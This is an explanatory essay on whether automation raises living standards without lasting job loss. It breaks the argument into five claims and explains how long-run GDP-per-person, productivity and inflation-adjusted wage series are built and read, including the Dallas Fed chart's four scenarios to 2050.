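# Automation and Rising Average Incomes: What a Century of Data Shows About Living Standards and Lost Jobs

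## The argument from rising incomes and the steps it depends on

Automation is the use of machines or software for tasks that people used to do. It has gone on for more than two centuries, and for most of that time people have argued about whether it makes workers richer or leaves them without work. A common argument in its favor starts from income per person, which has risen in the United States for a century and a half. Over the same period, machines took over much of the work on farms, in factories and in offices, yet most people who want a job still have one. People who make this argument conclude that automation is good for living standards and that those who fear for their jobs are mistaken.

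AI has revived the argument by reviving fears of job loss. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*, cites a March 2026 poll in which 70% of Americans expected AI to mean fewer job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier. One much-shared version of the chart comes from *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, by Wynne and Derr, two researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. According to Moneywise, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic has shared it and a Deutsche Bank analyst built a note to clients around it. Wynne and Derr are more careful than many people who use such charts, writing that productivity growth usually brings both job destruction and job creation, and that the scale of either is hard to predict.

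### Who makes the argument

Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, has repeatedly made the argument's claim about jobs. "There's no technology I'm aware of that ever reduced employment on net," she told a monetary policy forum in March 2024, as quoted in Axios' *Why AI could boost the economy faster than past technologies* (2024). In July she dropped the qualifier "I'm aware of" and ruled out any such case "in the history of all technologies", according to the San Francisco Fed's *SF Fed Reserve Chief Mary Daly at Fortune Brainstorm Tech Conference* (2024), though she added that nobody knows AI's full impact yet. She repeated the claim in February 2026. Axios' *How the San Francisco Fed is seeing AI reshape hiring* (2026) reports that she also saw the labour market slowing, even in industries that say they use AI.

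Daly's sentence describes the record but doesn't explain it. Burke and Sherk (2015) give an explanation in *Automation and Technology Increase Living Standards*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation. A machine cuts the cost of making a product, and competition forces the firm to pass the saving on as a lower price. Customers then buy more of the product or spend the money they save on other things, and the firms that make those things hire more workers. On this account, the fear of job loss is an example of what economists call the lump-of-labour fallacy, the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so any work a machine does is lost to people.

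*The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy* (George, 2026) is the fullest recent statement of the argument. David George is a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He reviews farm mechanisation, the electrification of factories and the spreadsheet, and finds that in each case workers moved into jobs that few people had foreseen. He assumes that human wants have no limit, so cheaper production leads to more production and then to new kinds of work. Lichtenberg points out that the firm has billions invested in AI companies, which stand to lose if the public comes to see AI as a job-killer. That is a reason to check George's evidence carefully, but it does not make him wrong.

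Officials and commentators make the same appeal to history. In a February 2026 speech, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said that innovation leads in the long run to "broadly shared increases in productivity and living standards", though he also warned of serious harm to some workers in the short run. In the newest example, *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Schlott (2026) argues that past technologies improved people's lives.

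### Who disputes it

Few of the critics deny that output rose. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson accept that machines made Britain's cotton industry enormously more productive in the early nineteenth century. But they reject the step from higher productivity to gains for workers, because new technologies "do not automatically benefit workers", in the words of an MIT summary of their research. Handloom weavers' wages collapsed while the industry boomed. Acemoglu and Johnson hold that workers gain when a technology creates new tasks for them or stimulates related industries, and when they also have enough bargaining power to claim a share. If they are right, average income can rise whether workers do well or badly, and one has to look at each period to find out which happened.

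The economist Anton Korinek objects to the next step, so he can grant that the Industrial Revolution rewarded workers in the end. He argues that if companies succeed in building AI that matches people across the board, "labor itself becomes optional for the economy". Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a survey for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, puts Korinek among the "alarmed". This camp also includes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who would "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs fully making up for the lost ones. Tawil's other two camps are the "patient", who expect change to take decades, and the "excited", who expect AI to create more work than it removes. The excited camp is divided. The investor Marc Andreessen writes that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will", while the labour economist David Autor thinks AI could restore middle-class work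 but calls this "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible".

So people who agree about the chart can disagree about nearly everything else.

### Five claims that need separate evidence

The argument is persuasive partly because it moves so quickly from a line on a chart to a conclusion about somebody's job. Slowed down, it contains five claims:

1. Average real income rose.
2. Typical people shared in the rise.
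3. Automation caused it.
4. Displacement did no lasting harm, either to total employment or to the people displaced.
5. AI will follow the same pattern.

A person can accept that average income rose and reject every line below it.

**Average real income rose.** Real income is nominal income, the amount in the money of its day, adjusted for changes in prices. Suppose a clerk earned $20 a week long ago and a clerk today earns $1,000. Nominal pay is 50 times higher, but if prices are 20 times higher, today's $1,000 buys what $50 bought then, so real pay is only 2.5 times higher. Testing the claim requires a long run of income figures and a price index, a measure of how a set of prices has changed, that is good enough to compare distant decades.

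The income figure on these charts is usually GDP per person, the value of everything a country produces in a year divided by its population. Wynne and Derr follow standard practice in using it to approximate living standards. But it differs from what people are paid, because it includes company profits and the output that goes into new factories. It also doesn't depend on how output is shared, so it would be the same if one family owned everything the country produced.

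**Typical people shared in the rise.** GDP per person is a mean, the total divided by the number of people, so it can rise while the median, the amount that half of people are above and half below, stays the same. Suppose five people have incomes of $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $50,000 and $60,000, so that the mean and median are both $40,000. If the richest person's income rises to $160,000 and the other four incomes don't change, the mean rises to $60,000 but the median is still $40,000. The mean would also be $60,000 if everybody had received $20,000 more, so GDP per person alone doesn't show which of the two happened.

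Proponents expect workers to share in productivity gains because, as Burke and Sherk argue, competition for workers compels employers to pay them in proportion to what they produce. RAND, a research organisation, states almost as a law that when productivity rises, prices fall, wages increase and people gain purchasing power. This may well hold over long periods, but it is a prediction that can be checked. Burke and Sherk check it by comparing productivity with average hourly compensation, meaning wages plus benefits such as employer-paid health insurance. That average is also a mean, so it does not settle what happened to a typical worker. The median worker's compensation, together with the incomes of households at the bottom, middle and top, would be better evidence.

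A related measure is the labour share, the part of income or output that goes to workers as compensation. If a firm produces $100 of output and pays its workers $60, the labour share is 60%. If output grows to $150 and pay to $75, the workers are better off, but their share drops to 50% and most of the gain goes to the owners. People could therefore describe the workers at the same firm as having gained or as having lost out, depending on which measure they use.

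**Automation caused it.** Labour productivity is output per hour worked, and it is where the effect of machines ought to appear. GDP per person depends on it, but also on how many hours people work:

GDP per person = output per hour × hours worked per person

GDP per person can rise without new machines. Suppose an hour of work produces $50 of output and the average inhabitant, counting children and the retired, works 800 hours a year. GDP per person is then $40,000. If more of the population takes paid jobs and the average rises to 1,000 hours, GDP per person grows by a quarter, to $50,000.

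Productivity can also rise for reasons that have little to do with replacing people. Workers may be better educated, a firm may organise its work better, or an invention may give people something new to make without taking a task away from anyone. In George's account of electrification, motors replaced shafts and belts, factories changed their layout, and new consumer goods came onto the market. He is probably right that all of this raised incomes, but only some of it is automation. A good test would compare industries or firms that automated heavily with similar ones that did not, and would try to separate the effects of machines taking over tasks from those of other changes in the period.

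The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a left-leaning research group in Washington, argues that if employers have great power over pay, then policy, institutions and norms have wide scope to influence wage inequality. In that case, gains in a given period may have been widely shared because of unions or minimum wages, and that sharing would not be proof that the benefits of automation spread without such help.

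The argument from rising incomes assumes that displacement did no lasting harm. Displacement is the loss of tasks or jobs to machines, whether or not the workers later find other work. Technological unemployment is lasting unemployment across the whole economy, which occurs when machines replace labour faster than new work appears. John Maynard Keynes, who made the term famous during the Great Depression, defined it as the saving of labour "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour", a passage that Burke and Sherk quote at length. A great deal of displacement can occur without any technological unemployment, yet the argument often infers from the absence of technological unemployment that displacement was harmless.

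An example from Tawil shows how. A shop replaces four cashiers with four automated checkouts and keeps one employee to watch over them. Output per worker quadruples, and three people lose their jobs. If the example is extended so that shoppers spend their savings in cafés, and the cafés hire three people, employment in the town returns to where it began and Daly's sentence is true of it. But if the cashiers earned $20 an hour and the cafés pay $14, the three cashiers each take a 30% pay cut by moving to the café jobs. If the cafés hire three school-leavers instead, the cashiers have no work, but total employment is still the same because it doesn't track what happens to individual workers.

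The absence of mass unemployment therefore does not show that no one was harmed, because it describes a total rather than each person within it. George conflates these claims when he discusses travel agents. Payrolls at travel agencies are about half what they were in 2000, and he writes that the agents who left "found work elsewhere in the economy". His evidence is that the share of the whole population in work, adjusted for ageing, is about the same as it was then. That shows that the economy absorbed the shock, but not what the former agents did next or what they earned. He adds that pay at travel agencies has caught up with the private-sector average, which is good news for those who stayed, unless the average rose only because the agencies shed their lower-paid staff first.

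Expert opinion on the question has the same gap. Burke and Sherk report that when the University of Chicago asked a panel of prominent economists whether automation had historically reduced employment in the United States, more than three-quarters agreed that it had not and only one disagreed. This is an impressive consensus about total employment, but the question did not cover what happened to displaced workers.

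Most proponents acknowledge this. Daly followed her 2024 remark by saying that technology disrupts "who wins and who loses". In her notes for the talk, quoted in MNI's *Fed's Daly Says AI Could Lead To Better Job Market*, she mentioned "difficult and lasting challenges" and said there is often a long gap between the loss of old jobs and the creation of new ones. George expects "painful transitions". Burke and Sherk allow that people who cannot adapt "could be hurt". But proponents tend to leave this concession out of their conclusions. Researchers can measure how many people were hurt, how badly and for how long. The natural evidence on total employment is the share of working-age people with a job over many decades. To measure the effects on displaced workers, researchers have to follow the same people for years after the machines arrive and compare them with similar workers whose jobs were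 not automated.

**AI will follow the same pattern.** No historical series, however long, can establish this. A record is a guide to the future only to the extent that its causes still operate, and at least one cause that proponents used to cite has weakened. In 2015, Burke and Sherk reassured readers that computers do only what a program spells out, and so struggle with tasks that vary from case to case. They said computers could write up routine company earnings but were unlikely ever to manage more complex news stories. Eleven years later, Barr describes systems that learn from examples and can do work whose rules nobody could write down.

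George argues, without relying on such limits, that anyone who predicts mass unemployment must assume that demand for thinking is about to run out, which he finds absurd. But Korinek's objection does not need that assumption, because demand for thinking could grow without end while machines supplied nearly all of it. Unlimited wants guarantee unlimited work for people only if some things remain that people do better or more cheaply than machines, or that customers prefer a person to do. Evidence on this has to come from AI itself, from how quickly its abilities spread across occupations, how fast firms adopt it, and whether the new tasks that appear go to people. According to the Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, many economists would rather argue about how hard the transition will be than about where the economy ends up. In February 2026, Barr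 thought the early research looked more like the gradual spread of an ordinary technology than like a "jobless boom", his name for rapid growth with widespread unemployment, but he did not rule the boom out.

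## How to read a long-run chart of income per person

Of the five claims, the one about average real income has the best evidence behind it, and the Dallas Fed chart is a good place to look at that evidence closely. Wynne and Derr published the chart in June 2025. It follows US GDP per person from 1870 to 2024, and they put the growth at about 1.9% a year. That sounds modest, but growth compounds, because each year's 1.9% applies to everything gained before it. After a century:

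1.019^100 ≈ 6.6

Income per person doubles about every 37 years. At that rate, it becomes 6.6 times as high in about a century and roughly 18 times as high over the chart's 154 years.

Compounding also turns small differences in the growth rate into large differences in income. Over a century, income growing at 1.4% a year quadruples, while income growing at 2.4% rises almost elevenfold. Even half a percentage point therefore matters, and choosing different start and end years can easily raise or lower the measured rate by that much.

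### How researchers built the series

Nobody measured American GDP in 1870. According to MeasuringWorth's *What Was the U.S. GDP Then?*, the US Senate asked for estimates of national income only in 1932, and the economist Simon Kuznets led the team that produced them. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's official series starts in 1929. For 1790 to 1928, MeasuringWorth offers a reconstruction by Louis Johnston and Samuel Williamson, who documented their sources and calculations in 38 pages of spreadsheets. Any American line that begins in 1870 uses reconstructed figures for its first 59 years, more than a third of the Dallas Fed chart.

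The definition of GDP was once in dispute. Kuznets wanted to leave government activity out of final output because he thought it mostly helps to produce other things. The Commerce Department disagreed, and from 1942 it counted government spending in full. The choice affects how one reads the 1940s, when GDP per person grew by 4.2% a year, according to a table from Crestmont Research, an investment research firm. Part of that growth was tanks and ammunition, which did not raise living standards at home.

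For other countries the usual source is the Maddison Project Database, compiled by the economic historians Jutta Bolt and Jan Luiten van Zanden. Its 2023 version covers 169 countries and runs to 2022. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* reproduces the database's figures and notes. The figures are in international dollars at 2011 prices. An international dollar is meant to buy the same amount in every country and every year. Bolt and van Zanden warn that no official statistics fully cover the components of GDP before 1900. For pre-industrial economies, researchers often have to infer output from wages and from the share of people living in towns.

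The notes also show how far such estimates can move. The older Maddison figures had the United States overtaking Britain early in the twentieth century. Newer research put American GDP per person 26% above Britain's by 1907–09. Bolt and van Zanden accepted this estimate, which meant the two countries were already level in 1880. They then had to choose which country's figures to revise. They revised Britain's for 1908 to 1950 and left the question of whether that was the right choice to future research.

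A correction of that size matters a lot to a historian of Anglo-American rivalry but much less to the argument from rising incomes. If the true American level in 1870 were 25% higher than the estimate, income per person would have risen about 14.5-fold since then instead of eighteenfold, and average growth would have been about 1.75% a year instead of 1.9%.

Measuring productivity requires a count of hours as well as output, and good counts of hours are harder to find. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) describes the official American series, which goes back to 1947. Statisticians divide an index of real output by an index of the hours that everyone works, including the self-employed and unpaid family members. They subtract paid leave and add work off the clock. The headline figure covers "nonfarm business", about 76% of GDP in 2025, so it leaves out government,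 non-profit institutions, households and farms. Leaving out farms is a drawback for studying automation, because the mechanisation of farming is a standard historical example.

Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat (2014) provide a longer series in *Productivity trends from 1890 to 2012 in advanced countries*. They divide GDP by total hours worked, which they calculate by multiplying the number of people employed by average working time. They use national accounts where these exist and historians' estimates where they do not. They also treat each country as if it had always had its present borders, which is a strong assumption for Germany. The first version covered 13 countries, and the Long Term Productivity project, which keeps the data up to date, now covers 23. They acknowledge that many of the figures are uncertain, including recent ones, and say only that the orders of magnitude are fairly reliable.

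### The United States in 1925 and 2026, and some other countries

The St. Louis Fed's FRED table *Real Gross Domestic Product* puts American output in 1929 at $1,191 billion in 2017 dollars. The country had about 122 million people, so GDP per person was about $9,800. Crestmont's table shows it growing by 1.9% a year in the 1920s, which would put it at about $9,000 in 1925. Multpl's *US Real GDP Per Capita* gives $71,771 for September 2026. Average real income is thus about eight times what it was a century ago, somewhat more than the 6.6 times that growth of 1.9% a year would produce.

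Figures like these can be mislabeled, so they are worth checking before they are repeated. Multpl, a financial data site, labels its number as 2012 dollars. But Equibles' *Real Gross Domestic Product (GDPC1)* lists total output for the third quarter of 2026 as $24,611 billion in 2017 dollars, and dividing that by a population of about 343 million gives almost exactly Multpl's number. Multpl's label is out of date, and a reader who trusted it would adjust the figure for five years of inflation that it already includes. The Dangerous Economist (2021), a blog, explains how to download the official table from 1929 onwards and divide each year's output by the population.

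Before adjusting for inflation, the 1929 figure was $858, according to FRED's *Gross domestic product per capita*. The choice of price index used to convert $858 into $9,800 is itself disputed.

Exchange rates can also distort comparisons between countries. World Bank figures in current US dollars, from FRED's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for United States* and *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for United Kingdom*, put GDP per person in 1960 at $3,000 in the United States and $1,398 in Britain, a ratio of more than two to one. The British figure falls from $2,059 in 1967 to $1,952 in 1968, although Britain did not become 5% poorer that year. The government had devalued the pound in November 1967, so the same output in pounds converted into fewer dollars. The Maddison figures are better for comparing living standards because they use international dollars, which avoid this problem.

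The American line is unusually steady. freerangestats.info's *Long term economic growth rates* (2026) plots the Maddison data since 1900 for nine countries, each against a line of constant growth. Australia follows a path similar to America's and grows slightly faster. Japan's income collapsed in the Second World War, recovered well until late in the century and then nearly stagnated, while China's growth only really began in the 1970s. Wynne and Derr call the relative steadiness of the rise remarkable, which is fair for the United States. But all of these countries had access to much the same machines, so machines alone can't produce steady growth.

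### The axis and the starting year

The freerangestats charts were made to see what a chart of Australian incomes should look like without the mistakes in the scale and labels of its vertical axis. Even in a chart without mistakes, the choice of axis can completely change the impression.

On an ordinary, linear axis, equal distances represent equal numbers of dollars. On a logarithmic axis, they represent equal ratios, so the step from $9,000 to $18,000 is as tall as the step from $36,000 to $72,000. Income that grows at a constant percentage rate is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but on a linear axis it is a steepening curve, which a reader may mistake for a rising growth rate.

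A linear axis can even make a slowdown look like a speed-up. In Crestmont's table, GDP per person grew by 3.2% a year in the 1960s and 1.4% a year between 2000 and 2024. At an income of $20,000, growth of 3.2% adds $640 a year. At $70,000, growth of 1.4% adds $980, so the line climbs more steeply although the growth rate has more than halved. A linear axis also makes early downturns look smaller. Between 1929 and 1933, American GDP per person fell by 29%, from about $9,800 to $6,969, but on a linear chart that reaches $72,000 the fall takes up only 4% of the height. Advisor Perspectives' *GDP Per Capita* uses a logarithmic axis so that readers can compare the relative size of recessions decades apart.

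The effect of the starting year is also easiest to see with the Depression. Real GDP per person rose 7.3-fold from 1929 to 2026, or 2.1% a year. From 1933 it rose 10.3-fold, or 2.5% a year. Much of the difference comes from people going back to work in the 1930s in factories that already existed, but a chart that starts in 1933 includes that recovery in the long-run trend. A line of constant growth between two end points, like those on the freerangestats charts, depends entirely on those two years. It is safest to compare similar moments in the business cycle, such as one peak with the next, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics does when it reports averages for whole cycles.

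### Output per hour and hours per person

GDP per person is output per hour times hours per person, and the hours depend in turn on how long each worker works and on how many people work at all:

GDP per person = output per hour × hours per worker × workers per person

This identity is true by definition because the hours and the workers cancel out. *GDP per capita and TFP in advanced countries* (Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat, 2017) uses a version of it to break down growth since 1890. (TFP is total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain.) Because the three terms are multiplied together, their growth rates approximately add up, which makes it easy to work out how much each contributed to growth in a given period.

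In Crestmont's table, American GDP per person grew by 1.7% a year in the 2010s. *The Future of U.S. Productivity*, a Kansas City Fed article by Çakır Melek and Gallin, puts the growth of GDP per hour at only 1.1%. The other 0.6 percentage points must have come from more hours of work per inhabitant. Unemployment fell from nearly 10% in 2010 to below 4% in 2019, so most of those hours probably came from additional workers rather than longer weeks. About a third of the decade's rise in average income therefore seems to have come from people getting back into work after the financial crisis. This split is approximate, since the sources may differ a little in coverage.

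In the years since, by contrast, productivity has accounted for essentially all of the growth in output per person. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, nonfarm output grew by 2.5% a year from late 2019 to mid-2026, with 2.1 percentage points coming from output per hour and 0.4 from total hours. Population grew by about 0.5% a year in the early 2020s, according to Crestmont, so hours per person hardly changed or fell slightly.

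Over the long run, the second pattern is the usual one. Bergeaud and colleagues find that output per hour was the main source of growth in the United States, the euro area, Britain and Japan between 1890 and 2015. Changes in total hours generally added little, because a long fall in hours per worker offset much of the growth in the number of workers. This supports Wynne and Derr's statement that productivity was the most important cause of the steady improvement in living standards, but it doesn't show what raised productivity.

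### Fast and slow periods of productivity growth

U.S. productivity has grown much less evenly than the line on the Dallas Fed chart suggests. The table shows annual growth rates. The first two rows cover the whole economy, while the others cover the business sector, some including farms and some not, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Period | Growth of output per hour, % a year | Source |
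|---|---|---|
| 1890 to the First World War | about 1.5 | Bergeaud and colleagues |
| After 1933, at the peak of the wave | around 5 | Bergeaud and colleagues |
| 1950–2009 | 2.5 | Çakır Melek and Gallin |
| 1973–95 | 1.44 | Çakır Melek and Gallin |
| 1995–99 | 2.84 | Çakır Melek and Gallin |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2010–19 | 1.1 | Çakır Melek and Gallin |

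American growth was fastest from about 1920 to 1970. Bergeaud and colleagues describe this period as one big wave, which rose between the wars and was already slowing in the decades after 1945. The 5% peak partly reflects recovery from the Depression, but growth was fast over the half-century as a whole. Crestmont's figures for each decade, compounded, give growth in GDP per person of about 2.4% a year from the 1920s through the 1960s, including the Depression, and about 1.8% a year from the 1970s through the 2010s.

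Productivity growth was slow between 1973 and 1995. Çakır Melek and Gallin mention the oil shocks and the exhaustion of earlier inventions as likely reasons. Growth then recovered for about a decade as firms adopted computers and the internet. Çakır Melek and Gallin calculate that output per hour would rise by 33% in twenty years at the 1973–95 rate, and by 75% at the 1995–99 rate. The boom faded around the mid-2000s, before the financial crisis, and the 2010s were the slowest decade on record.

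Much of the gap between the two rows for the years before the pandemic is probably another effect of the starting year. An average that begins in late 2007 includes the recession of 2008–09, when firms cut jobs faster than output fell and measured productivity jumped. An average that begins in 2010 leaves out that jump. Both figures are arithmetically correct, so people can quote 1.1% to call the period disappointing or 1.5% to defend it.

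A chart of income per person usually shows no change at the date of an invention, because the fast growth that follows can start decades later. Engineers had a practical dynamo, the generator that made electric power usable, in 1867, but American factories converted to electricity in large numbers only after 1914–17. Bergeaud and colleagues, following the economic historian Paul David, explain that owners still had working steam and water equipment, and that the full benefit came only when they redesigned whole factories around electric motors. The wave of fast growth reached Europe and Japan after the Second World War, decades later than the United States.

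The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the latest US figure: output per hour rose by 2.1% between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. That equals the average since 1947. FRED's *Real gross domestic product per capita* shows that real GDP per person rose by 1.8% over the same four quarters.

News reports often lead with a more exciting number, such as growth in a single quarter. The headline of the Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives an annualised rate, meaning the growth that a full year at that quarter's pace would bring. Quarterly rates vary a lot, and statisticians revise them. The same article reports that the second-quarter figure was revised from an initial 1.4% to 2.1%.

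### The four lines to 2050

To the right of 2024 the Dallas Fed chart has no data, only scenarios. Wynne and Derr draw four lines from there to 2050:

- An orange line continues the historical trend, with AI as one more technology that keeps growth at its usual rate.
- A green line adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for ten years.
- A red line shoots upwards. It stands for a benign "singularity", in which machines improve themselves faster and faster until they can produce everything and scarcity ends.
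- A purple line stands for human extinction, after machine intelligence overtakes ours and turns against us.

They call the red and purple lines hypothetical and saw little evidence in 2025 for giving either much weight. No statistical method could derive the lines from the data for 1870 to 2024, so the lines illustrate what some people expect and are not forecasts.

Wynne and Derr consider the green line reasonable and put its effect at "only a few thousand dollars" per person in 2050. The arithmetic supports this estimate. If GDP per person grows by 1.9% a year from its present level, it will reach about $113,000 in 2050, in 2017 dollars. An extra 0.3 points of growth a year for ten years would raise that by 3%, or about $3,400.

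But they took the 0.3 from the bottom of a range. Economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could add 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points a year in the decade after its widespread adoption, with a median of 1.5. An extra 1.5 points for ten years would raise income in 2050 by 16%, or nearly $18,000 per person, and an extra 3.0 points would raise it by about a third. Someone who shares the chart to show that AI will gently continue the past trend is relying on the lowest estimate in that range.

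### What GDP per person leaves out

Suppose that average real GDP has risen eightfold in a century. It does not quite follow that people are eight times better off.

One reason is that GDP is a gross measure. According to Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run*, it makes no deduction for the wear of buildings and machines or for the depletion of natural resources. A firm that replaces a worn-out computer adds to GDP, though nobody is richer. Some researchers therefore prefer net domestic product, which subtracts this depreciation. Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues (2025), in *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work*, use it to estimate that an hour of work worldwide produced about €0.7 in 1800 and €16 in 2025, after adjustment for differences in prices. For a rich country, subtracting depreciation should not change the measured long-run growth in income much. If depreciation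 rose from 10% to 16% of GDP over a century, for example, while GDP grew eightfold, net domestic product would grow about 7.5-fold.

Unpaid work is a bigger gap in GDP. When a parent who looks after a child at home takes a job and pays a nursery, GDP rises by the value of the job and the nursery's fee, although the childcare is not new. Over the past century many women moved from unpaid work at home into paid jobs. GDP counted their paid work without deducting the unpaid work they stopped doing, so it overstates the gain. Andreescu and colleagues count unpaid hours alongside paid ones for every region of the world, so researchers can see how much of a rise in paid work is new work and how much was previously done unpaid.

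GDP per person understates improvements in leisure and health. If people use higher productivity to work shorter weeks, it doesn't count their extra free time, because it values only what they produce. It also counts the cost of medical care but not the additional years of life, and an American born today can expect to live roughly twenty years longer than one born in 1925. Bergeaud and colleagues list the trade-off between work and leisure among the standard criticisms of GDP per person, along with its failure to measure inequality or whether growth can last. They still use it because economists have not agreed on how to weigh these factors in a single number.

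## How to adjust a century of incomes for inflation

A chart of real income combines two series, nominal incomes and prices, and readers seldom see either. Nominal US GDP per person rose 105-fold, from $858 in 1929 to $90,012 in 2025, according to FRED. On a linear axis, the line looks almost flat for the first three decades, because by 1960 GDP per person had reached only $3,001, a thirtieth of its 2025 value.

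The formula for turning a nominal amount into a real one is short:

real income = nominal income × (price index in the base year ÷ price index in that year)

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross domestic product (implicit price deflator)* puts the index at 8.778 for 1929 and 128.974 for 2025. In 2025 dollars, the 1929 income is therefore $858 × 128.974 ÷ 8.778, or about $12,600. After this adjustment, income in 1929 is a seventh of its 2025 level instead of a hundredth. Using a different base year changes the dollar figures but not their ratio.

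Nominal income rose 105-fold over the period, the product of a 14.7-fold rise in prices and a 7.1-fold rise in real income. Nominal income grew by about 5.0% a year, of which roughly 2.8 percentage points were inflation and 2.1 points were real growth, so inflation accounted for nearly three-fifths of the annual rate.

The two lines also differ over particular periods. Between 1929 and 1933 real income fell by 29%, but nominal income fell by 47% because prices also dropped by a quarter. From 1973 to 1980 nominal income rose by 87%, but consumer prices rose by 73%, so real income rose by only about 8%. Inflation still accounts for most of the nominal growth. In 2025 nominal income per person rose by 4.5% and prices by 2.8%. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* price index then rose faster, by 3.6% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

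### Fixed baskets and chained indexes

The formula's result depends on the price index, which has to combine thousands of prices that change at different rates. Suppose a household buys 10 apples and 10 oranges at $1 each. The next year, apples cost $2 and oranges still cost $1. The same basket now costs $30 instead of $20, so a fixed-basket index, which economists call a Laspeyres index, rises by 50%.

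But the household has probably stopped buying the old basket. Say it now buys 5 apples and 15 oranges. This basket costs $25, and would have cost $20 a year earlier, so an index built on it (a Paasche index) shows a rise of only 25%. The first figure is too high because it ignores the household's ability to switch. The second is too low because the household would have preferred more apples. A Fisher index takes the geometric mean:

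√(1.50 × 1.25) ≈ 1.37

If the household's income rose by 50% that year, its real income didn't change according to the fixed basket, but rose by about 10% according to the Fisher index.

A chained index repeats this calculation for each pair of neighbouring periods and multiplies the results, so its weights reflect changes in what people buy. Moulton (2018), in *The Measurement of Output, Prices, and Productivity*, explains that government statisticians do this for about 2,000 components of GDP. A comparison over a century needs a chained index, because a basket fixed in 1929 would include no televisions and would not match anyone's spending today.

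The drawback is delay, since statisticians also need to know what people bought in the later period. Final figures for the chained Consumer Price Index (CPI) come out 10 to 12 months late.

### Which index suits which question

Researchers who adjust American incomes mostly choose among five indexes.

| Index | First year | Coverage | Weights and method | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPI-U, the headline CPI | 1913 | What urban households buy for themselves | Fixed basket from household surveys, updated at intervals; past values never revised | Current inflation, contracts |
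| Retrospective CPI (R-CPI-U-RS) | 1978 | Same as CPI-U | Like CPI-U, but with most of today's methods carried back | Wages and incomes since 1978, on one method |
| Chained CPI (C-CPI-U) | 2000 | Same as CPI-U | Chained | Wages and incomes since 2000 |
| PCE index | 1929 | All household consumption, including health care that employers or government pay for | Chained; weights mainly from surveys of businesses; revised | Incomes and compensation over long periods |
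| GDP deflator | 1929 | Everything the country produces, including machinery and exports but not imports | Chained; revised | GDP per person, productivity |

The retrospective series exists because a long run of CPI-U mixes old methods with new ones. Statisticians have improved the CPI for decades but do not adjust its past values, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *R-CPI-U-RS Homepage*. Some of the old methods were poor. Until 1983, the CPI measured homeowners' costs from house prices and mortgage rates. This mixed the cost of living in a house with the cost of investing in one, and made the index jump when interest rates did. Winship (2024), in *Introducing the "More Accurate Consumer Price Index"*, reports that CPI-U rose 7.33% a year between 1967 and 1982, while an experimental version with the later housing method rose 6.67%.

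The prices an index includes can matter as much as how it is calculated. When the price of imported oil jumps, households pay more for petrol at once, but the GDP deflator leaves imports out, so it suits a country's output but is a poor measure for adjusting a worker's pay. Part of the gap between productivity and pay comes from deflating the two with different indexes. The PCE index has a milder version of this problem. It includes medical care that employers pay for, so it fits total compensation better than cash wages.

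Over the whole century, the PCE index and the GDP deflator give nearly the same answer. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal consumption expenditures (implicit price deflator)* starts at 8.787 in 1929 and rises 14.4-fold by 2025, while CPI-U rises nearly nineteenfold. Deflating the same nominal GDP per person with CPI-U therefore gives an increase of about 5.6-fold instead of 7.1-fold.

In 2021 a working group of officials from several federal agencies recommended adjusting household incomes with the chained CPI since 2000, the PCE index for 1959 to 2000, and CPI-U before that. Winship calls using CPI-U for the earliest years misguided because annual PCE figures go back to 1929, and he seems to be right. In 2023 the Census Bureau, which publishes median household income, adopted the chained CPI for years since 2000 but kept the retrospective CPI for earlier years.

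### Production workers' pay since 1973

Whether one of the best-known American wage series has stagnated depends on the price index used to adjust it. The series covers production and nonsupervisory workers in private firms, roughly four-fifths of private-sector employees. Before adjusting for inflation, they earned an average of $4.14 an hour in 1973 and about $28.95 in 2023, seven times as much.

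Winship's values for the PCE index are 100 for 1973 and 536.59 for 2023. The 1973 wage of $4.14 is therefore $4.14 × 536.59 ÷ 100, or $22.21, in 2023 dollars. Dividing the 2023 wage of $28.95 by $22.21 gives 1.30, a real gain of 30%. The table shows the same calculation for four other indexes. The retrospective and chained CPIs do not go back to 1973, so Winship joins them to older series.

| Price index | Rise in prices, 1973–2023 | 1973 wage in 2023 dollars | Change in real wage | Growth, % a year |
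|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPI-U | 6.86-fold | $28.41 | +1.9% | 0.04 |
| Retrospective CPI | 6.15-fold | $25.48 | +13.6% | 0.26 |
| Chained CPI | 5.76-fold | $23.86 | +21.3% | 0.39 |
| PCE index | 5.37-fold | $22.21 | +30.3% | 0.53 |
| Winship's corrected index | 4.33-fold | $17.91 | +61.5% | 0.96 |

The first row is the source of many headlines about fifty years without a raise, but it is the hardest to defend because it includes the old housing method and other errors that statisticians have since fixed. The last row is Winship's own estimate after removing every known bias. He works at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, and his index is more contestable than the official ones. It is reasonable to exclude both rows, which leaves a range from 14% to 30%.

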